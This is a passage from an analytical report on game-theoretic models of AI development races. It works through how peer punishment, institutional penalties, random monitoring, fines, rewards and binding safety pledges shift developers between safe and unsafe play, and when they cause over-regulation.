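There is little evidence on how the number of rivals affects actual behaviour. The human experiment used only pairs. Pham and colleagues ran an exploratory set of 180 races among three to five OpenAI language models and found that UNSAFE play did not rise or fall steadily with group size. The pattern differed from model to model. These races support only limited conclusions, because a language model can make a valid move without understanding the race. When the researchers tested a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it answered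 97% of questions about the rules correctly but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.

### When punishing costs as much as being punished

If neither trust nor reciprocity is reliable, developers could punish one another. The incentives paper adds a developer who always plays SAFE and responds to an UNSAFE move by slowing the offender down, losing some of its own speed in the process. Han and colleagues analyse the case where both lose the same amount of speed.

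If punishment slows both the punisher and the offender by 1 unit, the punisher goes from its normal speed of 1 to a stop, while the offender slows from 1.5 to 0.5.

The sanction starts in the second round, once the punisher has seen the first offence. By then the offender has covered 1.5 of the 100 steps. The other 98.5 steps take 197 rounds at half a step each, so the race lasts 198 rounds in all. In general, if both lose an amount *a* that is smaller than *s*, the number of rounds is

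*r* = (*W* − *a*)/(*s* − *a*),

which here is 99/0.5 = 198.

The offender still wins the whole prize because its only rival is making no progress. But the sanction makes it wait almost three times as long, so the prize is worth 10,000/198, or about 50.5 per round, instead of 150. The punisher wins nothing and keeps paying for its precautions.

The risk-dominance test needs four payoffs, again leaving out the small terms. A punisher earns *B*/(2*W*) against another punisher, since neither has anything to punish, and nothing against an offender. An offender earns (1 − *p_r*)*sB*/(2*W*) against another offender and (1 − *p_r*)*B*/*r* against a punisher. The punisher's strategy wins the test when

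*B*/(2*W*) > (1 − *p_r*)(*sB*/(2*W*) + *B*/*r*).

Multiplying both sides by 2*W*/*B* and rearranging gives

*p_r* > 1 − 1/(*s* + 2*W*/*r*).

With *r* = 198, the term 2*W*/*r* is 200/198, or 1.01, and the threshold is 1 − 1/2.51, or about 0.60 (0.62 with the full payoffs), compared with 0.78 without the sanction. The punisher completely stops its own development and cuts the offender's speed by two thirds, yet UNSAFE still prevails from 0.33 to 0.60, which is 60% of the original dilemma zone. In the commitment paper, Han and colleagues find a safety dilemma in this kind of case, even though every UNSAFE developer faces a sanction.

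Below the risk threshold of 0.60, the sanction can still turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. At a risk of 0.6, an offender among punishers earns about 22, far less than the punishers' 51, so cutting corners is no longer an advantage once everyone else is ready to punish it. But a punisher among offenders loses about 1 a round while the offenders earn 31, which makes punishment very hard to get started. Below the threshold, that disadvantage outweighs the advantage punishers have when they are common.

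Even the figure of 0.60 is optimistic, because it leaves out careful developers who don't punish. While everyone is careful, they earn the same as punishers and can replace them by chance. A corner-cutter can then take over again. Han and colleagues describe the resulting cycle, in which careful developers give way to corner-cutters, corner-cutters to punishers, and punishers to careful developers who don't punish.

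With all three strategies present and a copying strength of 0.01, the payoffs above imply that the population is still UNSAFE about 95% of the time at a risk of 0.7. At a risk of 0.75, it is UNSAFE about 49% of the time, compared with 96% without sanctions. If some careful developers leave the punishing to others, equally costly punishment therefore helps a good deal near the top of the dilemma zone but very little through most of the rest.

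A harsher sanction lowers the threshold further, even if the punisher loses as much speed as the offender. If both lose half a unit, the threshold is 0.72, and if both lose 1.25 units, it is 0.50. If both lose 1.5 units or more, both stop, nobody wins the prize, and the threshold drops to 0.33, so punishers beat offenders in the test throughout the dilemma zone. Han and colleagues therefore recommend the strongest possible effort to slow the offender. They note that in ordinary social dilemmas, by contrast, punishment promotes cooperation only when it harms the punisher much less than the offender.

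Many companies seem unlikely to halt their own work to stop a rival. A developer that did so would have to answer to its investors, and in the model it would have no prospect of winning the prize. An outside institution could impose the sanction without slowing the careful developer. A developer could also find a way to punish that slows it down less, and if it stayed fast enough to overtake the offender, it could win the race itself.

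## When safety is common but not wanted

At a disaster probability of 0.1, two developers who always skip precautions each earn about 69 per round (77 × 0.9), while two who always take them each earn 51. With no rules, copying leads every developer to skip precautions (UNSAFE), which is the desired outcome here. If a sanction then makes everyone careful, each developer's average payoff falls by about 18, or 26%. In the commitment paper, Han and colleagues describe this over-regulation as safety that is "abundant but not desired".

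The loss is largest for the safest technologies. In a short race, enforced safety reduces developers' payoff by a share 1 − 1/(*s*(1 − *p_r*)). With a speed advantage *s* of 1.5, the loss is a third when the risk *p_r* is zero, 26% when it is 0.1, 17% when it is 0.2 and nothing at the collective threshold.

The whole loss comes from delay. At a risk of 0.1, a SAFE developer earns more over a full race than an UNSAFE one, 5,100 against an average of about 4,620. If developers did not mind when the prize arrived, safe work would be the wanted outcome at any risk above about 1%, and over-regulation would almost disappear from the model. Anyone who claims that a real race is over-regulated therefore needs to say how much is lost through delay.

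### How a punisher wins the race

Over-regulation can arise in a short race only if careful developers do better than UNSAFE ones when the risk is low. This never happens when punisher and offender lose the same amount of speed, as in the previous section. Even the harshest punishment, which stops both, favours punishers only when the risk is above the collective threshold.

In the incentives paper, Han and colleagues also let the punisher and the offender lose different amounts of speed. They found that punishment suppresses UNSAFE work in the innovation zone when it slows the punisher only a little and the offender a lot. They argue this is because the punisher is then faster than the offender.

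Write *s_α* for the speed the punisher gives up and *s_β* for the speed the offender loses. From the second round on, the punisher moves at 1 − *s_α* and the offender at *s* − *s_β*. The punisher wins if it is still moving and is faster than the offender:

1 − *s_α* > 0 and 1 − *s_α* > *s* − *s_β*.

The second condition rearranges to

*s_β* − *s_α* > *s* − 1.

The sanction has to cost the offender more speed than it costs the punisher, and the difference has to be larger than the offender's original lead in speed. With a speed advantage of 1.5, the difference must be more than 0.5. (It must be very slightly more than that, because the offender gains half a step in the first round, before the sanction starts.)

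In the commitment paper's main example of a sanction that slows the punisher only slightly, the punisher loses 0.3 units of speed and the offender loses 1. The 0.7 difference is enough for the punisher to win. The offender also lost 1 unit in the earlier example, but it still took the prize because the punisher lost 1 unit too.

After the first round, the punisher has 99 steps left and moves at 0.7 steps a round, so it needs about 141 more rounds. The offender has 98.5 steps left and moves at 0.5 steps a round, so it would need 197. The punisher therefore wins the whole 10,000 after about 142 rounds, which averages about 70 a round. It also earns a little over 1 a round from the market after paying for its precautions. These payoffs come from the general formulas in the appendix to the incentives paper.

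| Own strategy | Rival is a punisher | Rival always UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Punisher | 51 | 71.5 |
| Always UNSAFE | 1.7 | 77(1 − *p_r*) |

A single punisher among UNSAFE developers earns 71.5, while the others earn about 77(1 − *p_r*) from one another. The punisher does better once the risk *p_r* is above about 0.07, so developers who copy success will start to copy it. All-SAFE is not the wanted outcome until the risk reaches 0.34, so between those two values punishers can spread even though the industry would be better off without them.

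### A prisoner's dilemma in reverse

When the risk is between 0.07 and 0.34, punishing is the better choice whatever the rival does, but two punishers earn less than two UNSAFE developers. The race is again a prisoner's dilemma, but the tempting choice is now to be careful and hold back anyone who is not, rather than to cut corners as in the dilemma zone.

At a risk of 0.1, an industry that starts out all UNSAFE goes through the following stages as developers switch one at a time.

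| Share of punishers | Payoff of a punisher | Payoff of an UNSAFE developer | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 (for the first to switch) | 69 | 69 |
| One quarter | 66 | 52 | 56 |
| Half | 61 | 35 | 48 |
| Three quarters | 56 | 19 | 47 |
| All | 51 | 2 (for the first to switch back) | 51 |

The first developer to switch from UNSAFE to punishing gains only about 2 but lowers its rival's payoff by nearly 68. Two UNSAFE developers together earn about 139 a round, while a punisher and an UNSAFE developer together earn about 73 because their race takes more than twice as long. The average payoff falls to about 47 while punishers still meet UNSAFE developers, and recovers to 51 only because no UNSAFE developers are left to punish.

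In an industry made up entirely of punishers, no developer has a reason to go back to skipping precautions, because the first to do so would earn 1.7 instead of 51. The threat of punishment is enough to keep everyone careful, so a regulator would see full compliance and no penalties, just as in the compliance zone.

The careful state can still break down if careful developers who don't punish replace punishers by chance, as in the previous section. At a risk of 0.1, skipping precautions becomes advantageous again once more than about a third of the careful developers don't punish.

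With all three strategies present and a risk of 0.1, the payoffs above imply that the population is UNSAFE in the long-run average about 12% of the time at a copying strength of 0.01, 3% at 0.1 and 1% at 1. Without the sanction, it would be UNSAFE nearly all the time. At a copying strength of 1, safe development is already as common as unsafe development when the risk is about 0.04. This agrees with the published results of Han and colleagues, who report over-regulation across a large part of the innovation zone for the same sanction.

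### What makes a sanction cheap enough

With the small terms dropped, a punisher that wins earns about 2(1 − *s_α*) in units of half the prize per round. It takes the whole prize, but at its reduced speed. UNSAFE developers earn *s*(1 − *p_r*) from one another. As long as the punisher wins its races, it can therefore spread from a single developer when

*p_r* > 1 − 2(1 − *s_α*)/*s*.

For *s_α* = 0.3 and *s* = 1.5, the short formula gives a risk threshold of 0.07, as before. At this speed advantage, a punisher that gives up a quarter of its speed or less can spread at any risk, even zero. One that gives up half can spread only if the risk is at least 0.33, which is also the collective threshold. The two thresholds are equal at one half whatever the speed advantage, because the collective threshold, 1 − 1/*s*, depends on *s* in the same way.

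Once the punisher wins, the formula doesn't depend on how much speed the offender loses, so the penalty doesn't have to be severe. If punishing doesn't slow the punisher, taking 0.6 from the offender's speed of 1.5 is enough, because the offender then moves at 0.9 and loses to the punisher, who moves at 1. Han and colleagues write in the incentives paper that over-regulation can follow when punishment is "too strong", but the payoffs suggest that a mild penalty is enough if it changes who finishes first.

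A larger speed advantage for UNSAFE developers protects innovation more. If they move three times as fast as SAFE ones, the sanction has to make the offender lose over 2 units more than the punisher. Even then, a punisher that gives up 0.3 can spread from a single developer only when the risk is above 0.53. UNSAFE development is still the wanted outcome up to a risk of 0.67, so over-regulation remains possible, but only in a smaller part of the innovation zone.

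The risk of a disaster plays almost no part in the punisher's success. When that risk is 0.1, the punisher gains by taking the prize from a faster rival, just as an UNSAFE developer gains by taking it from a careful one when there are no sanctions. In both cases most of the gain is a transfer from the rival, and developers copy successful strategies regardless of where the gain comes from.

A sanction that lets the sanctioner win is hard to tell apart from an ordinary attack on a competitor. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a developer might have bad motives for slowing a rival, for example through cyberattacks. Their model excludes such cases by allowing only SAFE developers to punish, and only after a rival has played UNSAFE. Real developers can complain about a rival's safety whether or not the complaint is justified. A self-interested company would also most like to use the same sanctions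 that produce over-regulation in the model, because they do it little harm and delay its rival for a long time.

How far this carries over to real markets depends on whether the punisher takes the whole prize when it finishes first. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that existing models of AI development and regulation mostly focus on winner-takes-all races. If the punisher in the example instead got a share of the prize proportional to its speed, it would earn about 42 a round rather than 71.5. At a risk of 0.1, it would then have no advantage over the UNSAFE developers around it.

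The incentives paper compares these findings with earlier research on social dilemmas, where excessive punishment does not generally lead to an unwanted outcome. Cooperation in those games is by definition better for the group, so there cannot be too much of it. Han and colleagues point out that in the race, which behaviour to encourage depends on the zone. Penalties applied regardless of zone will punish both useful and harmful risk-taking. Rewards for careful developers did not have this side effect in their results.

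### Unwanted safety without any sanction

Developers in a short race are too careful only if they face penalties, but the race paper finds that in a long race they can be too careful even without penalties. Suppose the race lasts a million rounds instead of 100, with the same prize of 10,000. Each developer's share of the prize is then worth less than a hundredth of a unit per round, so earnings depend almost entirely on the income from each round. Two SAFE developers earn 1 each per round, and two UNSAFE ones earn 2(1 − *p_r*) each, so all-UNSAFE earns more as long as the risk *p_r* is below 0.5.

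Developers who always play SAFE pass the even-mix test only when the risk is above about 0.64, so with two strategies there is an ordinary safety dilemma from 0.5 to 0.64. The result changes once some developers open with SAFE and then copy the rival's last move. With no chance of detection, the race paper's payoffs in a very long race are as follows.

| Own strategy | Rival opens SAFE, then copies | Rival always UNSAFE |
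|---|---|---|
| Open SAFE, then copy | 1 | 2 |
| Always UNSAFE | 2(1 − *p_r*) | 2(1 − *p_r*) |

Two reciprocators remain safe throughout and earn 1 each. If one side is always UNSAFE, the other joins it from the second round on, so a careful developer loses out to a careless one for only a small part of the race. Reciprocators pass the even-mix test when 3 > 4(1 − *p_r*), which means a risk above 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.5, imitation favours safe development even though everyone would earn more if all were UNSAFE. At a risk of 0.3, for example, reciprocators earn 1 each, 29% less than the 1.4 they would earn if all were UNSAFE. Han and colleagues conclude that risk-taking should be promoted in such a race, the opposite of what they recommend for the dilemma zone of a short race.

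In terms of *b* and *c*, the range runs from *c*/*b* to 2*c*/*b*. The speed advantage no longer affects it, and both ends are proportional to the cost of precautions, which hardly mattered in a short race. The standard values make that cost very high, because a SAFE developer takes in 2 a round and spends 1 of it on safety. If precautions took a tenth of its revenue instead of half, the range would shrink to risks between 0.05 and 0.1.

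The range widens with more competitors because the same market income is split among more developers, while each still pays the full cost of its precautions. In the supporting material's formulas, the upper end is *Nc*/*b* for *N* developers and the lower end stays at *c*/*b*. With three developers, the range runs from 0.25 to 0.75.

However, the calculation gives a reciprocator facing an UNSAFE rival a payoff of 2 with no risk of disaster, even though the reciprocator skips precautions in every round but the first. Under the race paper's rule, the risk is proportional to the share of rounds in which a developer skips precautions, so the payoff should be close to 2(1 − *p_r*). With that correction, reciprocators pass the even-mix test only when *p_r* is above 0.5. This is also the collective threshold, so the range in which safety is common but not wanted disappears.

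In the supporting material to the race paper, Han and colleagues reach the same figure in another way, by letting an UNSAFE developer's disaster destroy its rival's gains as well. The reciprocators' threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.33 if the rival loses half its gains, and to 0.5 if it loses all of them. They interpret this as shared risk making more room for beneficial innovation. It also shows how much the original result depends on reciprocators who can be reckless at no risk to themselves. The later papers tie the risk to the winner's conduct. This assumption has some justification, since the always-UNSAFE rival finishes half a step ahead, but winning a long race is worth almost nothing, so it is an odd basis for the risk of disaster.

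Unwanted safety of this kind is also less stable than the safety punishers enforce. Among reciprocators at a risk of 0.3, a lone UNSAFE developer earns 1.4 while the others earn 1, so UNSAFE can spread. Reciprocators can also spread among UNSAFE developers, and the two strategies earn the same when about 60% of developers reciprocate. The model ends up with only one strategy because it assumes that new strategies appear very rarely. If developers tried new strategies more often, one would expect a mixture.

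### Monitoring a long race

Penalties can produce over-regulation in a long race too, even without reciprocators. Han and colleagues treat the chance of being caught acting unsafely in the race paper's model as a simple form of regulation. This chance hardly matters in a short race, but in a long one a developer's payoff comes almost entirely from the income it earns each round, and it loses that income in any round when it is caught.

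When the chance of detection is one half and the risk is 0.2, a developer facing a SAFE rival earns 1 by playing SAFE and 0.96 by playing UNSAFE. Against an UNSAFE rival, it earns 1.8 by playing SAFE and 1.2 by playing UNSAFE. SAFE is better in both cases, so every developer plays SAFE and earns 1. Without monitoring, each would have earned 1.6 if all had played UNSAFE. The Next Web similarly reported that regulating "AI marathons" kept them from reaching their potential, and called this stifling over-regulation.

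Heavy monitoring can also hide the problem. In the race paper, the collective threshold includes the losses from being caught. If the detection chance is above about 0.71, two UNSAFE developers earn less than two SAFE ones even at zero risk, so the race is classified as in the compliance zone. Han and colleagues note that high detection removes the conflict in this way but leaves developers with a lower payoff. Judging whether the monitoring itself is excessive requires comparing the payoff when all developers are SAFE with what UNSAFE developers would earn without monitoring.

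A long race can fall into the "SAFE is common, UNSAFE is wanted" cell of the earlier table with or without monitoring. If a penalty keeps developers careful, easing it should help. But if they are careful because of reciprocity, there is no penalty to remove, and a government that wanted more risk-taking would have to encourage it directly.

### The ordinary meaning of over-regulation

People usually call an industry over-regulated when its rules are too burdensome. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), a paper on analysing AI policy, warns in this sense of poorly designed rules that suppress innovation, entrench established companies and cost more to comply with than they return in economic and social benefits. Race-model researchers use the word both in this sense and in the model's own. In *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game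 Theory*, Han (2022) labels the innovation zone over-regulated when sanctions are unconditional, and also worries that strict rules deter investors and burden start-ups more than large companies.

A rule can be burdensome without causing over-regulation in the model's sense. Suppose every developer, careful or not, had to spend an extra 0.5 a round on paperwork. All four payoffs would fall by about the same amount, so developers would be worse off but would make the same choices as before. A harsh penalty for UNSAFE work can also be justified if the race is in the dilemma zone.

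Rules that impose little visible burden can also cause a loss. In the cheap-sanction example, careful developers fill in no forms and pay no fines, and only the prospect of a rival's complaint holds anyone back. Detecting the 26% loss requires knowing how much faster the work could have gone and how likely it was to end in disaster. Counting pages of rules or adding up compliance costs would not reveal it.

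The model cannot show how a rule affects small companies, because all its developers are equally fast and pay the same for safety. A rule may protect large companies from new competitors whether or not it makes the industry too careful. Smaller companies might have good reason to object to a rule even when developers as a group gain from it.

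## Why a sanction on everyone tends to leave one failure or the other

Punishment that slowed both developers equally left much of the safety dilemma in place. Punishment that slowed the punisher only a little made developers careful even where they would have been better off going fast. The offender lost the same 1 unit of speed in both examples, so the severity of the penalty doesn't explain the difference. The results differed because of which developer did better when a careful one raced a careless one.

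### When SAFE meets UNSAFE

Since only careful developers punish, and only UNSAFE rivals, a peer sanction has no effect on a race between two SAFE developers or between two UNSAFE ones. Write S for a careful developer who punishes and U for one who always plays UNSAFE. All-SAFE pays more when

π(S, S) − π(U, U) > 0,

and imitation favours SAFE when

π(S, S) − π(U, U) > π(U, S) − π(S, U).

The second line is the risk-dominance test, rearranged. The left-hand sides are identical, so the tests differ only by how much more the UNSAFE developer earns than the SAFE one when the two meet.

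At the collective threshold, two SAFE developers earn the same as two UNSAFE ones, so the left-hand side is zero. If UNSAFE earns more when it meets SAFE, SAFE fails the selection test at the threshold and for some distance above it, which is a safety dilemma. If SAFE earns more, it passes the test at the threshold and for some distance below it, which is over-regulation. The race avoids both failures only if SAFE and UNSAFE earn the same when they meet.

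The table applies this to the standard values, with a speed advantage of 1.5. It shows the payoffs at the collective threshold, where the risk is about 0.34.

| Peer sanction | UNSAFE earns against SAFE | SAFE earns against UNSAFE | Even-mix test favours SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 101 | 0.6 | above 0.78 |
| Both lose 1 unit of speed | 36 | −1 | above 0.62 |
| Offender loses 1, punisher 0.3 | 1.7 | 71.5 | at every risk |
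| Both stop | 0 | −1 | above 0.35 |

Equality is hard to reach because the prize goes to whoever finishes first. A harsher penalty gradually reduces what the offender earns, but the offender keeps the whole prize until the punisher overtakes it, and then the whole prize changes hands. Peer punishment can close the gap gradually only by bringing both developers almost to a standstill. (A binding commitment equalises the mixed meeting differently, by letting a careful developer stop being careful when its rival promises nothing.)

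### An institution that slows every offender

If an outside institution imposes the penalty, careful developers lose no speed. In the commitment paper, Han and colleagues model this case with two strategies, always SAFE and always UNSAFE, and an institution that reduces the speed of UNSAFE developers by *s_β*. The institution also slows UNSAFE developers who race each other, so all three payoffs involving UNSAFE can change. Whether UNSAFE is the desired outcome still depends on what two UNSAFE developers would earn without the penalty.

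The following derivation is original to this report and assumes a very large prize and a penalty that always applies. Let *v* = *s* − *s_β* be the speed of an UNSAFE developer after the penalty. As before, payoffs are in units of half the prize per round.

If *v* is above 1, the offender is still faster than a SAFE rival and wins. SAFE earns 1 against SAFE and nothing against UNSAFE, while UNSAFE earns 2*v*(1 − *p_r*) against SAFE and *v*(1 − *p_r*) against UNSAFE. SAFE passes the even-mix test when

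*p_r* > 1 − 1/(3*v*),

which is always above 2/3, because *v* is above 1. If *v* is below 1, the SAFE developer wins the whole prize and earns 2 in the mixed meeting, or 3 in all. UNSAFE earns nothing against SAFE and less than 1 against UNSAFE. SAFE then passes the test at every risk, including zero.

With a speed advantage of 1.5, slowing offenders to 1.1 leaves the selection threshold at 0.70, while slowing them to 0.9 makes everyone careful however low the risk. No penalty of this kind puts the threshold at 0.33, where it should be. The same is true for any speed advantage below 3, because the collective threshold is then below 2/3 and these penalties cannot set the selection threshold that low. Above 3, an institution that knows the speed advantage can match the collective threshold by cutting the offender's speed to a third. For example, slowing a developer from 4.5 to 1.5 puts the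 selection threshold at 0.78, equal to the collective threshold.

The table gives the selection threshold for the two penalties that Han and colleagues simulated.

| Speed advantage | Collective threshold | No penalty | Loss of 0.5 | Loss of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.73 | SAFE at every risk | SAFE at every risk |
| 1.75 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.73 | SAFE at every risk |
| 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
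| 4 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

In the published simulations, which use a copying strength of 1, Han and colleagues found that both penalties caused over-regulation in the innovation zone. The smaller penalty caused less, but it also did less to reduce UNSAFE work in the dilemma zone. One reason, from the derivation, is that a loss of 1 makes everyone careful whenever the speed advantage is below 2, while a loss of 0.5 does so only below 1.5. On a map of speed and risk, the area over-regulated by the larger penalty is more than three times as large as the area over-regulated by the smaller one. In faster races, both penalties leave a dilemma, but the larger one shrinks it more.

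A fixed penalty therefore tends not to change behaviour in the races where enforcing safety would reduce payoffs most. In the race paper, Han and colleagues find the highest payoffs where the risk is low and the speed advantage is large, and warn that a misplaced rule would destroy those payoffs. A penalty of 1 unit would not make developers in such a race careful if skipping precautions made them more than twice as fast. Where the penalty does make them careful, they lose at most half their payoff.

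But a penalty that fails to change behaviour can lower payoffs just as much. At a risk of 0.1, slowing every UNSAFE developer from a speed of 1.5 to 1.1 leaves them all UNSAFE, so the race is not over-regulated in the model's sense. Their average payoff still falls from about 69 to 51, the same as if the penalty had made them careful.

### Penalties that hit the collective threshold

There are exceptions. One is the peer punishment that stops both developers, which brings the selection threshold down to the collective one because the mixed meeting is then equal apart from the cost of precautions. (In discussing milder punishment, Han and colleagues write that the condition for SAFE is easier to meet when the race takes fewer rounds. Their formula implies the opposite, and so does their advice to punish as hard as possible.)

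That result again leaves out careful developers who do not punish. When this report's calculation includes them, with a copying strength of 0.01, the population is UNSAFE about 86% of the time at a risk of 0.7 and more than 99% of the time at a risk of 0.5.

Random detection might also work if getting caught put the prize at risk. In the race paper, an offender who is caught loses only that round's income. Han and colleagues also considered a longer penalty that takes income from later rounds, but the short-race results did not change because the offender could still win the prize.

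Suppose instead that a regulator stops each UNSAFE developer completely with probability *q* and otherwise leaves it alone. This calculation is again the report's own and assumes a very large prize. A SAFE developer facing an UNSAFE rival wins whenever the regulator stops the rival, so it earns 2*q* on average. The UNSAFE rival earns 2(1 − *q*)*s*(1 − *p_r*). If both developers are UNSAFE, the regulator keeps the prize from them only by stopping both, which happens with probability *q*² if it catches them independently, so each earns (1 − *q*²)*s*(1 − *p_r*).

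At the collective threshold, *s*(1 − *p_r*) is 1. The two strategies earn the same against an even mix there when

1 + 2*q* = 2(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*²),

which gives *q* = √6 − 2, or about 0.45. The answer is the same for every speed advantage, so a regulator could set this penalty without knowing either the risk or the speed. It would need to know how many developers are racing, however. With five of them, the probability would have to be about 0.73.

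This penalty leaves developers UNSAFE in the innovation zone, as it should, but in a fifth of two-developer races it stops both, so nobody wins and about 20% of the payoff from wanted innovation is lost. At a risk of 0.2, UNSAFE developers would earn about 49 instead of 62, slightly less than the 51 they would get if the regulator made everyone careful. The loss also depends on how inspections work. If they catch either both developers or neither, the right probability of catching them is 0.40 and the loss is 40%.

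A fine could avoid this waste. Han and colleagues mention fines for companies liable for harmful AI among existing proposals. In the two-developer model, a guaranteed fine of two thirds of an UNSAFE developer's total earnings would set the selection threshold at 1 − 1/*s*. If the government shared the proceeds equally among all developers, the industry as a whole would lose nothing and the incentive to copy would not change.

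Small errors in setting the fine would matter, though their effects would be less abrupt than with a loss of speed. With a speed advantage of 1.5, a fine of 60% would leave a dilemma at risks up to 0.44, and a fine of 70% would cause over-regulation at risks down to 0.26. With five developers, the correct fine would be about 91%. The government would also have to catch every offender and collect most of the winnings from a company that had just come to dominate its market. I think the fine is therefore more useful as a proof that equality is possible than as a policy.

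### Why not penalise only dangerous races?

An alternative is to apply sanctions only in races whose risk is above the collective threshold. Suppose half the races in an industry have a risk of 0.2 and half have a risk of 0.5, all with a speed advantage of 1.5. The average payoff is about 50 if everyone is UNSAFE and 51 if a regulator makes everyone act safely. If the regulator could identify the riskier races and require safety only in those, the average would be about 56. Here, good information would raise developers' average payoff by about a tenth, before subtracting the cost of obtaining it.

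That information is hard to get in time, the problem Collingridge raised in *The Social Control of Technology*. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

A technology becomes harder to change once businesses and other technologies depend on it. Collingridge called this dependence entrenchment, and Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience*, identify it as one of his central examples. A short race to dominate a market makes the timing worse, because by the time widespread use reveals the risk, the winner may already have that dominance and a strong interest in keeping it.

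A regulator's knowledge can also be biased. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters' argument that political pressure leads fisheries officials to interpret uncertainty optimistically and allow too much fishing. If the same happened with AI, regulators would tend to mistake dilemma-zone races for innovation-zone ones. Developers would have good reason to encourage this, and the regulator would probably depend on them for much of its evidence.

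Collingridge's argument does not prove that targeting must fail, because a new technology can have familiar risks, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out. A new industrial process, for example, may emit a pollutant whose effects chemists already understand. Nuclear power and civil aviation fail less predictably, but a small number of competent operators can build precautions into designs and routines. The article finds control harder when the causes of harm are new, when the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or when the technology's capabilities are broad and poorly defined.

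AI products probably vary in this respect. A regulator may know a lot about how a medical device can injure patients, even if the device uses a new model. It will know less about a general-purpose system that people can apply to almost anything. Han and colleagues make a similar distinction in the incentives paper, suggesting strong sanctions for aircraft, medical products and biotechnology, where it is possible to establish early that the risk is high.

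According to Liebert and Schmidt, Collingridge looked for ways to keep technologies controllable after their introduction. They object that his criteria for doing this, if taken seriously, could prevent new technologies from being developed at all. In the race model's terms, keeping a product easy to change or withdraw might be one more precaution that slows a developer down, and a developer who skipped it would gain the same kind of advantage as from skipping other precautions.

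### Rewards for careful rivals

When the risk is unclear, Han and colleagues consider rewards a safer choice than punishment. Their model includes a developer who always plays SAFE and helps a rival who does the same. This help, which might be shared knowledge or staff, raises the rival's speed by *s_β* and lowers the helper's own by *s_α*. Two such developers help each other, so both move at 1 + *s_β* − *s_α*.

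A rewarder gives no help to an UNSAFE rival, so the mixed meeting stays as unequal as it was without rewards. What changes is the payoff of two rewarders, who finish sooner and share the prize. They earn 1 + *s_β* − *s_α* each, and the rewarder's strategy passes the even-mix test against UNSAFE when

*p_r* > 1 − (1 + *s_β* − *s_α*)/(3*s*).

If help slows the giver as much as it speeds up the recipient, the threshold does not change. Punishment that slows the punisher and the target equally can reduce it from 0.78 to 0.62. Help also lowers the threshold to about 0.62 if it gives the recipient 1 unit of speed and takes 0.3 from the giver. Punishment that takes 1 unit from the target and 0.3 from the punisher favours SAFE at every level of risk.

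Rewarders also lose to careful developers who accept help without giving any, because these free riders outrun them and take the whole prize. Free riders therefore replace rewarders, and in the dilemma zone UNSAFE developers eventually replace the free riders. Rewarders stay rare, but Han and colleagues find that they can still increase safe development, because they displace UNSAFE developers and are soon replaced by free riders, who are also careful.

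In their simulations, punishment reduces UNSAFE work in the dilemma zone at least as much as rewards do, except that rewards do better when the giver loses a lot but the recipient gains much more. In one published example, the giver loses 1.5 units and the recipient gains 3, which lowers the threshold to 0.44. The advantage can be small. At a risk of 0.7 and a copying strength of 0.01, the payoffs imply that the population is UNSAFE about 84% of the time with these rewards, compared with the 86% calculated earlier for punishment with the same two values, which stops both developers.

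The weak performance of rewards is a benefit in the innovation zone, because free riders again replace rewarders and UNSAFE developers then replace free riders, which leaves UNSAFE work common. The payoffs suggest another reason why rewards avoid over-regulation. To pass the even-mix test, two rewarders have to earn more than three times as much as two UNSAFE developers. So if rewards do make rewarders successful, the industry is better off when everyone rewards than when everyone is UNSAFE.

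This depends on help adding more to the recipient's speed than it takes from the giver's. In the example with values of 1.5 and 3, two careful developers who help each other move at 2.5, well above the UNSAFE speed of 1.5, and earn about 126 each. At a risk of 0.1, UNSAFE developers earn 69. Copying still leads to UNSAFE, so developers miss an outcome much better than either of the two that define over-regulation. Competitors who could help each other this much would presumably already have some arrangement to do so.

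An institution could pay the cost instead, for example by funding faster safety testing for every careful developer. By this report's calculation, the selection threshold can fall to 2/3 or below only once such support makes SAFE developers as fast as UNSAFE ones. If it makes them faster, SAFE wins when it meets UNSAFE, and imitation favours SAFE at every level of risk. Developers would then also earn more when everyone was careful, so this would not count as over-regulation. But the model would include the benefit of the support and not the public money spent on it, which might buy very little in a low-risk race.

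Han, Santos and colleagues conclude in *Voluntary safety pledges overcome over-regulation dilemma in AI development* that neither simple sanctions nor simple rewards can fully solve the problem when data on risk are scarce. Combining them doesn't help in the peer version. In the incentives paper's simulations with all four strategies, punishers accept help from rewarders without giving any and soon replace them. UNSAFE work is then about as frequent as with punishment alone, and low-risk races are still over-regulated.

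## What a binding commitment changes

In every arrangement so far, careful developers take precautions regardless of who their rival is. In the commitment paper, Han and colleagues let developers learn more about a rival first. Before the race, each of the two developers decides whether to sign a binding agreement to play SAFE. The agreement takes effect only if both sign, and only signers who break it face the sanction.

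Han and colleagues compare five strategies.

| Strategy | Signs? | If both have signed | If there is no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest refuser | No | – | UNSAFE |
| Cheat | Yes | UNSAFE | UNSAFE |
| Punishing signer | Yes | SAFE, and slows down a cheat | UNSAFE |
| Non-punishing signer | Yes | SAFE | UNSAFE |
| Unsigned safe developer | No | – | SAFE |

The main change, shown in the last column, is that both kinds of honest signer take precautions only with a rival who has also signed. With one who refused to sign, they skip precautions from the first round.

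### Why the two thresholds meet

Take the standard payoffs and let punishing signers race honest refusers, ignoring for now any cost of signing.

| Own strategy | Rival is a punishing signer | Rival is an honest refuser |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing signer | 51 | 77(1 − *p_r*) |
| Honest refuser | 77(1 − *p_r*) | 77(1 − *p_r*) |

Three of the four payoffs are the same, because any race with a refuser in it is a race between two UNSAFE developers. Signers pass the even-mix test when

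51 + 77(1 − *p_r*) > 77(1 − *p_r*) + 77(1 − *p_r*).

One term cancels on each side, leaving 51 > 77(1 − *p_r*), which is the condition for the collective threshold. Since a signer and a refuser earn the same when they meet, the selection threshold between them equals the collective threshold, whatever the speed advantage.

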